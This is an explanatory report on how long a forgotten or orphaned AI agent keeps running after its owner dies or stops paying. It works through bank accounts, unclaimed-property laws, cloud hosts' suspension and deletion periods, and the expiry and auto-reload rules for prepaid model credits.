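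Charges can't continue as long on a credit card that the owner paid by hand. Suppose the owner dies on 1 March with nothing yet owing on the card. The statement at the end of March includes the agent's charges, and payment is due in late April. When nobody pays, the bank can refuse further charges, though it may allow some. US bank regulators generally expect lenders to write off card debt that is 180 days past due, which here would be late October. The charges could therefore continue for almost eight months after the death, but a cautious bank would stop them much sooner. The first missed payment would also come sooner if the owner already had a bill to pay in March.

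Many people pay their credit card bill automatically from a bank account, so the card doesn't become overdue while the account has enough money. A debit card draws on the account directly. In both cases, the bank balance and the owner's other bills determine how long the payments can last.

### How long the money lasts

For an account with steady payments in and out:

months until the money runs out = balance / (monthly payments − monthly deposits)

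Suppose the owner leaves $6,000 in the account and no further income arrives. If the only expense is an agent costing $60 a month, the money lasts 100 months, or more than eight years. If $1,500 a month in other bills is also paid from the account, the money lasts less than four months.

The agent may keep running after the other bills go unpaid, though. After three months, $1,320 is left. If the $1,500 is a single mortgage payment, the bank rejects it in the fourth month because the balance is too low. The $1,320 can then fund the agent for another 22 months, provided the bank doesn't charge fees for rejected payments. If the $1,500 is many small bills, they will probably empty the account during the fourth month.

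The owner's bank account won't run out of money as long as deposits at least match payments. A pension or a tenant's rent can keep arriving if the payer doesn't know the owner has died, and a joint account may still receive the surviving partner's salary.

Automatic payments seem to have continued for about 15 years after a man's death in Valencia, Spain. Firefighters found the man, named Antonio, dead in his flat in October 2025, and he had probably died around 2010, according to GNA's *Spanish man found dead in his flat after 15 years* (2025). The authorities had taken no action because payments for the flat were still arriving, according to The Olive Press (2025). Murcia Today reports that his utility bills and community fees were paid automatically from his pension, which had not stopped. The accounts don't fully agree, since BB.LV's *Dead Pensioner Lived in Apartment in EU Country for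 15 Years* (2025) mentions a utility debt of 11,000 euros that his pension had only partly paid off.

### The case of Pia Farrenkopf

More detailed financial records exist for Pia Farrenkopf, who lived alone in Pontiac, Michigan. She resigned from her job in May 2008 with $87,199.80 in her bank account, which received no more deposits, according to AP's *Woman whose mummified body found in Pontiac home remembered* (2015). She made her last withdrawal, of $1,500, on 25 February 2009.

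One woman's bills, including her mortgage, were on automatic payment. Nobody knows exactly when or how she died, and investigators confirmed only that she was seen alive in early 2009. Inman's *Bank paid dead woman's mortgage for years* reports that she probably had $54,000 in the bank at her death. The last withdrawal was in March 2013, according to the county sheriff, cited in a Reuters report (Bailey, 2014).

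After the mortgage payments stopped, the lender foreclosed on the house. In January 2014, two inspectors went into the garage, and one opened the door of a car to look for the registration but didn't notice her body inside. Two workers who had come to repair the roof found the body on 5 March.

Early reports, including one by CNN (2014), put her death at least six years before the discovery, but the sighting in early 2009 rules that out. The automatic payments therefore continued for about four years at most after her death, and almost another year passed before anyone found her. If she died soon after her last withdrawal, the $54,000 lasted about 49 months, or roughly $1,100 a month.

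Several things delayed the discovery. A neighbour cut her grass, her mail went to a post office, and her family was used to hearing nothing from her for years. Bailey also notes that she had no relatives nearby. Most people would be missed sooner, and cases like hers and Antonio's reach the news because they are unusual. They show that payments can continue for years after a death, but not how often this happens.

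An agent paid for from Farrenkopf's account might not have lasted the full four years. A mortgage payment taken directly from a bank account doesn't depend on a card, but a server host usually charges one. Her card could have expired during that time, and she couldn't have collected a replacement from the post office or activated it. At $60 a month, her $54,000 would have paid for an agent for 75 years. If a dead owner leaves savings and few other bills, a failed card or the bank will almost certainly stop the charges before the money runs out.

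### Do automatic payments keep a bank account active?

In the United States, unclaimed-property laws require banks to hand over money that its owner appears to have abandoned to the state, which holds it for the owner or the heirs. The transfer could end an agent's payments while the account still has money in it, but only if the bank treats the account as abandoned.

The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Unclaimed Property Act* (2016), a model law that states can adopt, generally treats a bank deposit as abandoned after three years without any sign of interest from the owner. Signing in, writing to the bank, and automatic withdrawals that the owner authorised earlier all count as interest and restart the period. A monthly charge for a forgotten agent can therefore keep a dead owner's bank account active.

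That fits poorly with the rule's purpose. According to the Uniform Law Commission's comment, a sign of interest should be verifiable evidence that owners are aware of their property. An automatic charge shows only that they once authorised it. *The Power of Positive Legislation*, a presentation by Mayer, Carlton and colleagues, a group of state officials and industry advisers, makes this objection using the example of a deceased owner. It recommends counting only what owners do themselves.

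The law varies by state. Mayer and colleagues count only 13 states that have adopted the model law or one inspired by it, and some of those have changed this rule. The District of Columbia kept it, according to a passage from its code quoted on the banking forum BankersOnline. Florida excludes any automatic deposit or withdrawal that the owner previously authorised.

Illinois and Idaho have narrower exclusions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 102-0734* excludes recurring payments through the Automated Clearing House, the US network for direct transfers between bank accounts. Debit card charges normally go through a card network instead. Read literally, the Illinois exclusion would cover an automatic payment towards a credit card bill but might not cover a server host's charge to a debit card.

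States are still changing these rules. Under a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, bank accounts whose only activity is recurring transfers would apparently not count as unclaimed funds, though the summary in Kelmar's *Legislation & Regulation Update* (2025) is ambiguous.

The wording could add several years to the running time of the agent funded by the $6,000 account. If automatic withdrawals count as the owner's activity, the account can pay $60 a month for 100 months before the money runs out. If they don't count and the period is three years, the account still has $3,840 when the law presumes it abandoned. The bank must then try to contact the owner before transferring the money to the state, and the agent can keep running until the transfer.

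## How soon is a server stopped after a bill goes unpaid?

Some hosts stop an unpaid server the day after the bill is due, while others let it run for months. Three smaller hosts that publish a timetable wait one to 14 days. AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud and DigitalOcean don't publish how long they wait. The longer periods on their help pages are mostly retention periods, which don't extend how long an agent can run.

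### AWS: from the missed payment to suspension

AWS's customer agreement of 1 June 2026 lets it suspend a customer who has broken the payment terms as soon as it gives notice. The agreement sets no minimum wait, so a customer whose card has failed has no contractual right to another day of service. If the customer still hasn't fixed the breach 30 days after the suspension, AWS can end the contract immediately.

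In practice, AWS seems to wait longer than it has to. In *my website is down even after payment*, a thread on the company's support forum, someone told a customer that unpaid charges alone don't generally affect running services and that suspension follows several missed payments.

Customers' reports on the same forum range from less than a month to nine years:

- In a thread titled *Please edit your question* (2026), a customer reported a suspension on 31 May 2026 over about $114 for May. If this was the invoice that AWS issued in early May for April's usage, the company waited four weeks at most. If it was for May's own usage, AWS must have billed before the month ended, which the contract allows when it suspects that a customer won't pay.
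- The founder of a start-up wrote in *Unexpected Billing, case unassigned after 4 days, need assistance with $2K refund* that the company's free credits ran out around December and that AWS suspended the account in February over $1,717.65. The first bill would normally have arrived in early January, so the wait was probably between four and eight weeks.
- In *Cancel everything*, a customer who had signed up about ten years earlier and never used the service described a threat of suspension after 108 months without paying.

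The last customer was confused about the account and may have misread its history. People post on a support forum when something has gone wrong, so these cases can't show how long AWS usually waits. They do make it unlikely that AWS applies the same waiting period to everyone.

### What suspension does to a running AWS server

AWS says the holder of a suspended account can't use it except to view billing information and contact support. This leaves unclear what happens to a program already running on a rented server.

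In *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, a forum user wrote that AWS doesn't immediately "terminate" running servers when it suspends an account, and that charges continue to build up. This doesn't establish that the servers keep running, because AWS could stop them without terminating them. According to AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges*, terminating a server deletes it permanently, while stopping it switches it off so that the owner can start it again later.

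In *FOR TWO DAYS, MY ACCOUNT IS LOCKED AND EC2 IS DOWN*, a customer who ran a voting website found the server in the "stopped" state after a payment problem. (EC2 is AWS's server rental service.) *Have you ever wondered what happens to your AWS resources*, a blog post about another suspended account, reports that the servers were also stopped, but intact.

In *Urgent* (2025), a third customer couldn't connect to their servers after an overdue bill, and the websites on them were down, although the control panel listed the servers as "running". The customer had already paid by then, so the servers may have been partway through being restored. A hosted agent might still be able to work on a server that nobody can reach from outside, because most of its connections go outwards, to the model service and to messaging apps, but the customer didn't mention whether outgoing connections worked.

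Suspension probably stops the agent. Even if the machine stayed on, requests to AWS's own services would fail, so an agent that bought model access or kept files there would lose them immediately.

AWS treats databases more harshly than servers. When it suspends an account for non-payment, it saves a copy of each managed database and deletes the original, according to an answer in the forum thread *RDS*. An owner who pays in time still has to restore each database from its copy. An agent that keeps its memory on the server's own disk avoids this problem.

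### From suspension to deletion at AWS

AWS gives customers 30 days from suspension to pay and recover the account, according to a help page updated on 6 March 2026. It then closes the account, and 60 days later it makes the closure permanent and deletes the contents. If AWS suspended an account on 1 July, the agent would probably stop that day, and AWS would close the account on 31 July and make the closure permanent on 29 September.

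These periods used to be longer. AWS's *My account is suspended, and I want to regain access* (2016), as updated in January 2019, allowed 90 days before closure and 150 days before permanent termination. A reply in the forum thread *how to open my terminated aws account* quotes a version from around 2024 that allowed 30 days before closure and another 90 before termination.

| Version of the rule | Suspension to closure | Closure to permanent closure | Total |
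|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 90 days | 60 days | 150 days |
| Around 2024 | 30 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| March 2026 | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |

The 2019 row assumes that AWS counted both periods from the suspension.

AWS's pages disagree about when an account closure becomes permanent. Its instructions for reopening a closed account still say 90 days. AWS's guide to account states applies the 90 days to accounts closed by the holder or by AWS, so this doesn't seem to be a separate rule for customers who close their own accounts. An heir who finds a suspended account is safer planning on the shorter period.

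Even the shorter period may be an overestimate. According to the version from around 2024, AWS could delete resources at any time during a suspension. Under the current contract, AWS promises not to delete a departing customer's data for 30 days, unless AWS ends the contract over an unpaid bill.

The debt can keep growing after the agent has stopped. AWS holds customers responsible for charges during a suspension, though it may choose not to bill them unless the account is reinstated. It can also add interest of 1.5% a month, which is 90 cents on a debt of $60. The owner can't reduce the charges by deleting the server, because neither the owner nor AWS support staff can delete resources in a suspended account.

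Paying the overdue charges in full by credit card normally reactivates the account within minutes, although it can take up to a day. Reactivating the account may not restart the agent. In the thread about the voting website, an unsigned reply told the customer that they should be able to start the server once the account was active again, which suggests that somebody has to start it manually.

### Microsoft Azure

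Microsoft also doesn't publish how many days pass between a missed payment and the loss of service. While an Azure subscription is past due, Microsoft warns the owner that it will disable the subscription, but the servers keep running. The agent stops when the subscription reaches the "warned" state, at which point Microsoft takes services offline and stops charging for them.

If nobody deals with the warning, Microsoft disables the subscription. It then releases the servers' temporary internet addresses, so an agent that later comes back may have a new address. Any outside service that accepts requests only from the old address would then reject its requests.

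Microsoft's *Resolve past due balance for your pay-as-you-go Azure subscription*, a page from around 2023, covers customers who signed up online with a credit card. If they forget to pay, Microsoft cancels the service and deletes their data 90 days after the service ends. For disabled subscriptions in general, Microsoft allows 1 to 90 days, depending on the type of subscription.

A late payment is more likely to restart an agent on Azure than on DigitalOcean, where the owner has to turn each server back on. Microsoft expects most resources to resume automatically after it reactivates a subscription, which can take up to 24 hours, but it advises customers to check them and restart them if necessary. An accountant who pays an old Azure debt could therefore restart a forgotten agent without knowing it exists.

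For a subscription paid by card, only the registered account administrator can settle the balance in Azure's control panel, according to Microsoft. If the same card also paid for other Microsoft services that are now overdue, the administrator has to pay for those too. A relative who wants to save one $10 server may have to get into the dead owner's account and pay a much larger bill.

### Google Cloud

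After a bank declines a payment, Google Cloud may stop the customer's services until the payment goes through, according to its *Resolve Cloud Billing issues*. Google Cloud doesn't publish a minimum wait before stopping them. It may also restrict an overdue account by slowing its services, blocking access to some workloads or refusing to create new projects. An agent on a restricted account might keep running but respond slowly or lose a service it needs.

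How soon the first charge fails depends partly on the size of the bill. Google charges many customers on the first day of the month and whenever their costs reach a threshold. With a threshold of €500, a customer who spends €1,675 in a month pays €500 three times during the month and the remaining €175 on the first day of the next. If the card stops working on the 2nd, an agent that runs up costs quickly could cause a failed charge within days, whereas one that spends little would not cause one until the following month.

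When Google Cloud suspends a billing account, it stops every service in every project linked to that account. This includes access to Gemini, Google's AI model, even if the customer still has prepaid credit for it. An agent that gets its server and its model from the same Google account can therefore lose both over a few dollars of unpaid server time. If its owner had bought the model from another company, the agent would still stop when it lost its server, but the owner could use the remaining credit on another machine.

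The servers may not stop at once. Google warns that machines can keep running, and incurring charges, for a short period while the shutdown takes effect across its systems, but it doesn't say how long. This warning is about accounts suspended for unusual activity, though a shutdown for non-payment probably works in much the same way.

Google Cloud warns only that it might remove servers after "a protracted period" if a billing account stays invalid. The only fixed period it gives is a 30-day window for recovering a project, which is a group of services that share settings and billing, after the project has been shut down. Shutting down a project is different from losing the billing account that pays for it. Google may permanently delete some of the project's resources before the 30 days end.

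If the owner pays in time, they may still have to restart the servers by hand. Servers that use a local SSD, a fast disk attached directly to the physical machine, can't be restarted at all.

### Smaller hosts

#### DigitalOcean

DigitalOcean's late-payment policy no longer gives fixed times. Under an earlier, undated version, DigitalOcean deleted all of an account's resources after 14 days of suspension. By 18 March 2026, DigitalOcean's *Why can't I find my app* described suspension after a "prolonged time" and deletion after "additional time". Even the older version did not give the length of the grace period, so nobody could have used it to work out when an agent would stop.

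DigitalOcean's guidance on extensions is also inconsistent. In a support answer edited in July 2024, DigitalOcean said customers could get an extension through its support staff. In its May 2026 policy, it says it doesn't offer extensions but can help customers find "other solutions", though an absent owner won't ask for an extension or other help.

#### Liquid Web

Liquid Web is one of the few hosts that give a number of days for both suspension and deletion. Its *Past Due Invoice* sets suspension at 14 days after the past-due notice and deletion at 28 days without payment. In the meantime, the company retries the stored card every Monday.

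Suppose a charge failed on 1 April 2026 and Liquid Web sent the notice the same day. It would try the card again on 6 and 13 April, then take the server offline on 15 April, after a two-week grace period. If somebody paid during the two-week retention period that followed, Liquid Web would restore the services automatically. Otherwise, it would delete the server on 29 April, along with any backups it held.

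#### Hetzner

Hetzner sets a deadline for payment but not for suspension. Its *Payment Overview* (2025), last changed on 28 July 2026, gives customers ten days to pay an invoice, after which Hetzner sends reminders and warnings. If the customer still doesn't pay, Hetzner decides case by case and may lock the servers, cancel them or delete the whole account. An established customer's server therefore usually keeps running for at least those ten days, though Hetzner doesn't guarantee this.

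Hetzner changed its payment rules during 2026. Under the version of 10 February, new customers had only five days to pay their first invoice. Late payers could ask staff to unlock their servers or reverse a cancellation, and Hetzner decided those requests case by case. Since July, Hetzner has unlocked accounts automatically when it processes the payment, unless it has already sent a notice of termination, which it won't reverse.

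When an invoice is very late, Hetzner accepts only a bank transfer, which can take up to two weeks to arrive. An heir could send the money before the notice of termination and still lose the server because the payment arrived after the notice.

#### Hosts that wait a few days

Some low-cost hosts wait much less time. VPSDime suspends a server three days after the due date and deletes its data after ten, according to *When invoices are due, and what happens if you don't pay*. Time4VPS suspends a server after one day, adds a €1 late fee after two and terminates the service after three. It says in one place that the data can't be recovered after seven days, but elsewhere that it can't recover any terminated server, so the data may be gone after three.

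These hosts give customers more notice before the bill is due. VPSDime issues a renewal invoice 14 days ahead, and Time4VPS issues one 15 days ahead. This helps an owner who reads email, but not an agent whose owner has died.

The short wait may also reflect how customers pay. When a charge fails, a postpaid host such as DigitalOcean is already owed for a month of service, and the customer may be more willing to pay while the server is still running. VPSDime starts a new service only after the customer pays, so a customer who doesn't renew has usually paid for everything up to that date, and the host would be providing any extra days for free.

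Contabo, another low-cost host, warns in *What happens if I miss a payment?* of suspension followed by cancellation. It adds that data loss "cannot be excluded" if the customer neither pays nor gets in touch, as would be the case with an absent owner.

### How a storage company replaced its timetable

Wasabi rents out file storage rather than servers, but its rules show how a provider can replace precise dates with vague ones. The older version, Wasabi's *Pay-Go Delinquency Timing*, set out what would happen day by day:

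| Days after the invoice fell due | What the customer could do |
|---|---|
| 0–30 | Use the account normally, while Wasabi retried the card and sent warnings |
| 31–60 | Read stored files but not upload new ones |
| 61–89 | Nothing, because Wasabi had made the account inactive |
| 90 onwards | Nothing, and Wasabi would delete the account |

An agent that saved its notes to Wasabi could have kept reading them for 60 days but could not have saved anything new after 30 days. Whether it could keep working with old notes would depend on how its owner had programmed it.

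In the later version, Wasabi's *Pay-Go*, services "usually" stay active for the first 30 days. After that, the customer risks suspension, and Wasabi may delete the data after an unspecified period. Wasabi also warns that the timing can change and exceptions may apply.

Wasabi may never have guaranteed the older timetable. On a separate page about card payments, it warns that an account can be suspended and deleted after a third failed charge. Under the timetable, Wasabi tried the card in the first few days and again on days 12 and 25, so the third failure could have come well before day 30.

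Backblaze, a competing storage company, still publishes its periods for unpaid accounts. Its *B2* service keeps working fully for 30 days, then stops for two weeks, after which Backblaze may delete the data at any time. Backblaze sends the first warning within 48 hours and another every five days, and it reserves the right to change these periods.

### The published periods compared

Some providers count from a failed charge and others from the invoice's due date or a past-due notice, so the figures in this table aren't exactly comparable. For automatic payments, these dates are usually within a few days of each other.

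| Provider | Date of the rule | Grace period | Effect of suspension | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | March 2026 | Not published | Account unusable; servers stopped, according to most customer reports | 90 days, although other AWS pages imply 120 |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Around 2024 | Not published | Servers released, storage read-only | 1–90 days, depending on the subscription |
| Google Cloud | Undated | Not published | All services stop, after a short lag | Not published |
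| DigitalOcean | May 2026 | Not published | Servers powered down | Not published; formerly 14 days |
| Hetzner | July 2026 | Not published; payment due within 10 days | Servers locked or cancelled | Not published |
| Liquid Web | Undated, online in 2026 | 14 days | Servers offline | About 14 days |
| VPSDime | Undated | 3 days | Server offline | 7 days |
| Time4VPS | Undated | 1 day | Service suspended | 2–6 days |
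| Backblaze (storage) | Undated | 30 days | Storage service stops | At least 2 weeks |
| Wasabi (storage) | Undated, later version | Usually at least 30 days | Not specified | Not published |

Retention periods vary at least as much as grace periods, but the two don't have to match. Azure may keep an agent's files for three months after stopping it, while a host with a long grace period could delete everything soon after suspension.

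The running-time formula uses only the grace-period column. If a card failed on 1 April, an agent would stop on 2 April at Time4VPS, 4 April at VPSDime and 15 April at Liquid Web, the three server hosts with published figures. For the other hosts, *G* is an estimate. Several weeks is plausible for AWS, based on two reports from customers with ordinary paying accounts, but two cases are weak evidence, and the real figure could be a few days for one customer and many months for another.

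### Why providers don't commit to a date

Keeping a customer who hasn't paid costs a provider money. Wasabi's *Auto Renew* says the company can't offer a grace period at the end of a subscription because its data-centre suppliers charge it for stored data whether or not the customer pays. A server host has a similar problem, because a machine reserved for one customer can't earn money from another.

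On the other hand, most hosts want to keep a customer whose card has just expired. Switching off that customer's website over $6 could lose years of future payments. A fixed deadline would treat this customer the same as someone who signed up with a stolen card. Fraudsters would also know exactly how long they could use a server for free. Providers don't generally give this as their reason for withholding a timetable, but Hetzner cites abuse and fraud as its reason for acting faster against new accounts.

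A customer's history could strongly affect how long a host waits for payment. Suppose a host charges $6 a month and expects an established customer who pays the overdue bill to stay for another two years, bringing in $144. Leaving the server on for one more month costs the host at most $6 in lost rent, so it is worth doing if it raises the chance of keeping the customer by more than about 4 percentage points. If the host expects a new customer to stay only two months and pay $12, the extra month must raise that chance by more than 50 points. The host would reasonably wait for the first customer and suspend the second.

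A host may be more patient with an account that has a good payment record, which favours agents that have been running for a long time. An owner who dies after paying for three years leaves such a record. But if an owner forgets an agent in its first month, the account has no payment record, and Hetzner may lock the server early if the first charge fails.

Customers who get in touch also benefit more from a provider's discretion. They can explain a delay, ask for help or promise to pay by a certain date, and the provider may delay stopping the server while it waits. An agent with a dormant account has nobody to do this for it, so its grace period may be shorter than the ones customers describe on forums.

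### Invoices, employers and resellers

Businesses often pay by invoice instead of by card, which can delay the first missed payment. AWS China, for instance, gives customers 30 days from the billing date. If it bills on 1 April for usage in March, payment isn't late until 1 May. By then, a server running since 1 March has gone two months without payment, and the grace period hasn't started.

Somebody has to approve each invoice, which is a drawback for an unattended agent. If the only person responsible has left, the first invoice after their departure goes unpaid, even though their old card on file might have worked for years. But if the company's accounts department pays any familiar supplier, the agent could keep running indefinitely.

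Under its agreement, AWS can also suspend a customer that has stopped operating in the ordinary course of business or is being dissolved, even if no payment has failed. AWS would first have to find out, so a small start-up whose founders abandon it may keep its servers until the card stops working.

The person using a server isn't always the one who pays for it. With AWS's billing transfer, one account receives and pays another organisation's invoices. In its billing guide, AWS tells users whose bills are transferred to take billing questions first to the owner of the paying account, because that owner controls the cost data and receives the invoices.

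A reseller or consultant who pays for a client's servers in this way can keep an agent running longer. If the client stops paying but the reseller keeps paying AWS, AWS has no reason to suspend the servers. How long they keep running then depends on the reseller. A reseller with hundreds of clients might take months to notice one small unpaid server, or might shut it off after a week to protect a thin margin.

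The arrangement can also make the agent stop sooner. If the reseller goes out of business or falls behind on its own bill, a client who has paid every invoice on time can still lose the server. An employee's agent on a company account faces the same risk, since it depends on the company's payments and not on anything the employee does. For such an agent, the *F* and *G* in the running-time formula are those of whoever pays the provider, and the owner's own card may not matter.

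## How long do prepaid credits and free plans last?

Unless auto-reload is on, an agent that runs on prepaid credit stops when the credit runs out or expires, whichever comes first, so its owner can work out the end date in advance. Newly bought model credit from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google expires after one year in most countries. Free server trials end sooner, after 30 days at Microsoft, 90 days at Google Cloud and six months at AWS.

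### Balance and expiry

For a single purchase of credit:

days left = the smaller of (balance / daily spending) and (days until the credit expires)

Suppose an owner buys $100 of credit that expires after a year. If the account uses 50 cents a day, the credit lasts 200 days. At 10 cents a day it would last 1,000 days, but it expires after 365 and the owner loses the unspent $63.50. The table compares this with a 180-day expiry, which OpenAI applies to some purchases in Japan.

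| Daily spending | How long $100 would last without an expiry | With a one-year expiry | With a 180-day expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 1,000 days | 365 days | 180 days |
| $0.50 | 200 days | 200 days | 180 days |
| $5.00 | 20 days | 20 days | 20 days |

If prepaid credits expire after one year, an account that uses less than about 27 cents of credit a day reaches the expiry date before its balance runs out, so a larger initial purchase adds no time.

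Daily spending can change once the owner is gone. An agent that only answers its owner's messages will spend almost nothing, so its credit will probably last until the expiry date. An agent with scheduled jobs keeps spending at about the same rate.

Each purchase has its own expiry date, so spreading purchases out can keep a low-cost agent running longer. Suppose the owner buys $50 of credit on 1 January 2026 and another $50 on 1 July, and the agent spends 10 cents a day. If the service uses the oldest credit first, the first purchase pays for the agent until it expires on 1 January 2027, and the second until it expires on 1 July 2027. The agent runs for 546 days, compared with 365 if the owner had bought all $100 on 1 January 2026.

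### OpenAI's terms

Credits purchased from OpenAI expire after one year, and the company won't extend them. But credits bought in Japan after 13 November 2026 expire after 180 days, a rule that was not in an earlier version of OpenAI's page on the subject. OpenAI's *Service credit terms*, updated on 1 January 2026, allow such changes because they set a one-year expiry unless the company specifies otherwise at the time of purchase.

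OpenAI's auto-reload is on by default. It restores the balance to a level the owner chooses, with an optional monthly limit. If a reload fails and the remaining credit runs out, the agent's requests return a billing error.

A prepaid service can keep running briefly after the credit runs out. OpenAI may still process some requests, which leaves a negative balance that it deducts from the next purchase. It doesn't say how long the delay before cut-off lasts.

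OpenAI removes credit equal to any payment that the cardholder disputes, so a dispute can end the credit early. An executor who asks the bank to reverse a dead owner's recent charges might stop the owner's agent without knowing about it.

### Anthropic's two kinds of credit

Credits for Anthropic's model service expire after one year, and the company won't extend them. Under its *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024), closing the account ends them immediately.

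Subscribers to the Claude Max, Ultra and Team plans can also claim a monthly allowance of credit for the model service. Anthropic spends this allowance before any purchased credit, and any unused allowance expires at the end of the billing cycle. If the allowance covers all of an agent's requests, its purchased credit goes unused while its expiry date approaches. The agent then depends on the subscription renewing each month. If a renewal fails after more than a year, the purchased credit will have expired and can't replace the allowance.

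The other kind, which Anthropic calls usage credits, lets subscribers keep using Claude after they reach their plan's limits, so it matters only for an agent that runs through a subscription. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, usage credits bought on or after 7 December 2026 generally expire after 12 months, though the period differs in some countries. Credits bought earlier don't expire.

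Anthropic lets customers spend usage credits only while they have an active paid plan, even if the credits never expire. If an account has $500 of usage credit when the card fails and the subscription lapses, the credit stays on the account but the agent can't use it to keep running.

### Google's model service

Google sells prepaid credits for its Gemini model service in purchases of $10 to $5,000, and they expire after 12 months, according to its *Billing* guide. When the balance reaches zero, every access key in every project on the same billing account stops working at once. Google doesn't automatically move these projects to its free tier, so an agent can't continue with a free model unless somebody first turns billing off.

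An agent can stop while its owner's Google account still has promotional credit. Google spends eligible Google Cloud credits before the prepaid balance, but only while the prepaid balance is above zero. If an owner buys $10 and also has a large promotional credit that lasts two years, the promotional credit would pay for everything, the $10 would expire after 12 months, and the agent would then stop.

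New Gemini customers may have had to prepay since 23 March 2026, and Google is now moving existing ones to prepaid billing too. It tells them to switch and buy credit before the date in their account notice to avoid an interruption. An absent owner won't do either, so an agent on postpaid billing could lose its model even though the card still works. The change covers only Gemini, and the customer's other Google Cloud services stay on postpaid billing.

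### Resellers and rented graphics processors

OpenRouter resells access to models from many companies. Its *Terms of Service*, last updated on 31 August 2026, allow it to expire unused credit 365 days after purchase but don't require it to, so an owner can't be sure that the credit will end on that day. OpenRouter accepts cryptocurrency as well as cards, so agents can pay from their own wallets.

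Some model services set no expiry on prepaid credit. According to Runware's *Do credits or funds expire?*, purchased credit stays available until the customer uses it. At 10 cents a day, $100 of Runware credit could last 1,000 days if the service and its prices stayed the same.

Runpod rents out servers with graphics processors, which an owner might use to run an open model. Customers must prepay, and Runpod updates their charges every five minutes. When the balance reaches zero, Runpod stops all of the customer's servers and permanently deletes any without a network volume, a separate disk that survives when the server stops. An agent that keeps its memory on the server itself therefore loses that memory the same day.

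DigitalOcean's cheapest graphics server costs $0.76 an hour. At that price, $100 of credit lasts about five and a half days, so expiry hardly matters.

Vast, a competitor, also stops servers when the balance reaches zero but keeps charging for their storage. If the customer has saved a card, Vast periodically charges it to cover the negative balance, according to Vast's *Billing*, so an absent owner could pay to store an agent that no longer runs. Without a saved card, Vast deletes the server and its data. Customers with an established history get a short time before deletion, based on their average daily spending, but the agent has already stopped by then.

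| Service | When purchased credit expires | Auto-reload | What happens at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One year, or 180 days for newer purchases in Japan | On by default during setup | Requests fail, sometimes after a delay |
| Anthropic, model service | One year | Customer turns it on | Requests fail |
| Anthropic, subscriptions | Generally 12 months if bought from 7 December 2026, otherwise never | Customer turns it on | Only the plan's included usage remains |
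| Google | 12 months | Customer turns it on | All keys on the billing account stop |
| OpenRouter | 365 days, if the company chooses | Customer turns it on | Requests need new credit |
| Runpod | No expiry in its billing guide | Customer turns it on | Servers stop |

### How auto-reload removes the end date

An owner who buys $100 of credit without auto-reload can lose at most $100. Auto-reload removes that limit. Under Anthropic's contract, a customer who turns it on authorises recurring charges to the stored payment method until they opt out.

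The time between charges is the reload amount divided by daily spending. An agent that spends 50 cents a day and reloads $10 at a time charges the card every 20 days, for a total of about $183 a year. How long this can continue depends on the card, the bank account behind it and whether the owner notices.

The reload amount also affects how long the agent runs after the card fails. The table compares the $10 reload from the earlier example with a $100 one, if the threshold is still $5 and the card fails at a random point between reloads:

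| Amount added each time | Balance when the card fails | Time left at 50 cents a day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5–15 | 10–30 days | 20 days |
| $100 | $5–105 | 10–210 days | 110 days |

An owner who chose a large reload to avoid frequent charges has given the agent an extra three months on average, which is longer than any grace period published by the server hosts in the previous section. The extra time helps only if the server also keeps running.

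Runpod advises its larger customers to set a low-balance alert at $3,000 to $4,000, which it says leaves about 72 hours to react to a failed or delayed automatic payment. That implies these customers spend $1,000 or more a day. If the payment fails and nobody acts on the alert, the servers stop about three days later.

After the card fails, a nearly idle agent can run for at most a year on its last purchase of credit, because credit expires after a year at OpenAI, Anthropic's model service and Google. While the card works, old credit expiring should lower the balance enough to trigger an automatic reload. If so, the owner will pay for a reload about once a year even if the agent does almost nothing.

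### Monthly limits and agents that stop and start

A monthly limit can make an agent stop partway through the month and start again on the first of the next. If the agent begins each month with no credit, the number of days it can run is:

days running in a month = the smaller of (monthly limit / daily spending) and (days in the month)

Take an OpenAI customer whose agent spends $1 a day. Auto-reload restores the balance to $15 whenever it falls to $5, up to a limit of $20 a month, and the balance is zero when June begins:

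1. On 1 June, auto-reload buys $15 of credit.
2. By the end of 10 June, the balance is down to $5. A full reload would cost $10, but only $5 of the monthly limit remains, so OpenAI may add just that.
3. The $10 now in the account lasts until the end of 20 June, when requests start to fail.
4. On 1 July, a new limit applies and auto-reload can buy credit again.

The agent works for 20 days and is inactive for ten. With an $18 limit, it would stop on 15 June, because the $3 left under that limit after the first reload is below OpenAI's $5 minimum purchase.

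The agent will restart only if the service buys new credit when the month begins, even though the balance fell below the threshold weeks earlier, and if the agent is still trying. A program that sends a request every morning should get errors until the credit is renewed and then work again, but one that shuts itself down after repeated failures will stay off.

Google has a similar limit on automatic purchases, and reaching it switches auto-reload off until the next month. Google also caps how much customers can use. Customers in the lowest paid tier can spend $250 a month on Gemini, after which Google pauses the service until the first of the next month, even if they have credit left. OpenAI's reload limit doesn't stop customers from using credit they already have.

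AWS also lets paying customers who signed up through its newer route cap a project's monthly spending at $20 or more. When the project reaches the cap, AWS pauses it and stops its servers until the next month. AWS's *Compare sign-up options* shows that accounts opened through the older route can't set a cap, and AWS had released the new route to only some customers.

Monthly limits make it hard to tell from outside whether an agent has stopped for good. If an agent is silent for ten days, its payment card may have failed, or it may only have used up the month's credit. A limit may also keep a forgotten agent running longer, since it prevents the unusually large charge that would remind the owner to cancel.

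### AWS's free plan

AWS replaced its free offer for new customers in July 2025. Under its terms of 9 July, a new customer receives $100 of credit and can earn up to $100 more by completing set tasks. The free plan ends after six months or when the credit runs out, whichever comes first. The first $100 covers about $17 a month for six months, so a small server will usually reach the six-month limit.

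When a free plan ends, AWS suspends the account and the owner loses access to everything in it. AWS keeps the data for 90 days, and the owner can recover it in that time by upgrading to a paid plan. After that, AWS erases the account. Most new customers don't have to give a payment method when they sign up, so AWS may have no card to charge instead.

According to InfoQ's *AWS Introduces New Risk-Free Account Plan with Enhanced Free Credits*, AWS notifies account owners when 50%, 25% and 10% of the credit remains, and again 15, seven and two days before the six months end.

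Under AWS's older offer, customers who opened an account before 15 July 2025 had 12 months of free use, after which AWS charged its standard rates. When the free period ended, a forgotten agent on one of those accounts started to cost money rather than stopping, and it kept running if the stored card worked. The last of these free periods ended in July 2026, so any such agent still running now either incurs charges or stays within AWS's permanent free allowances.

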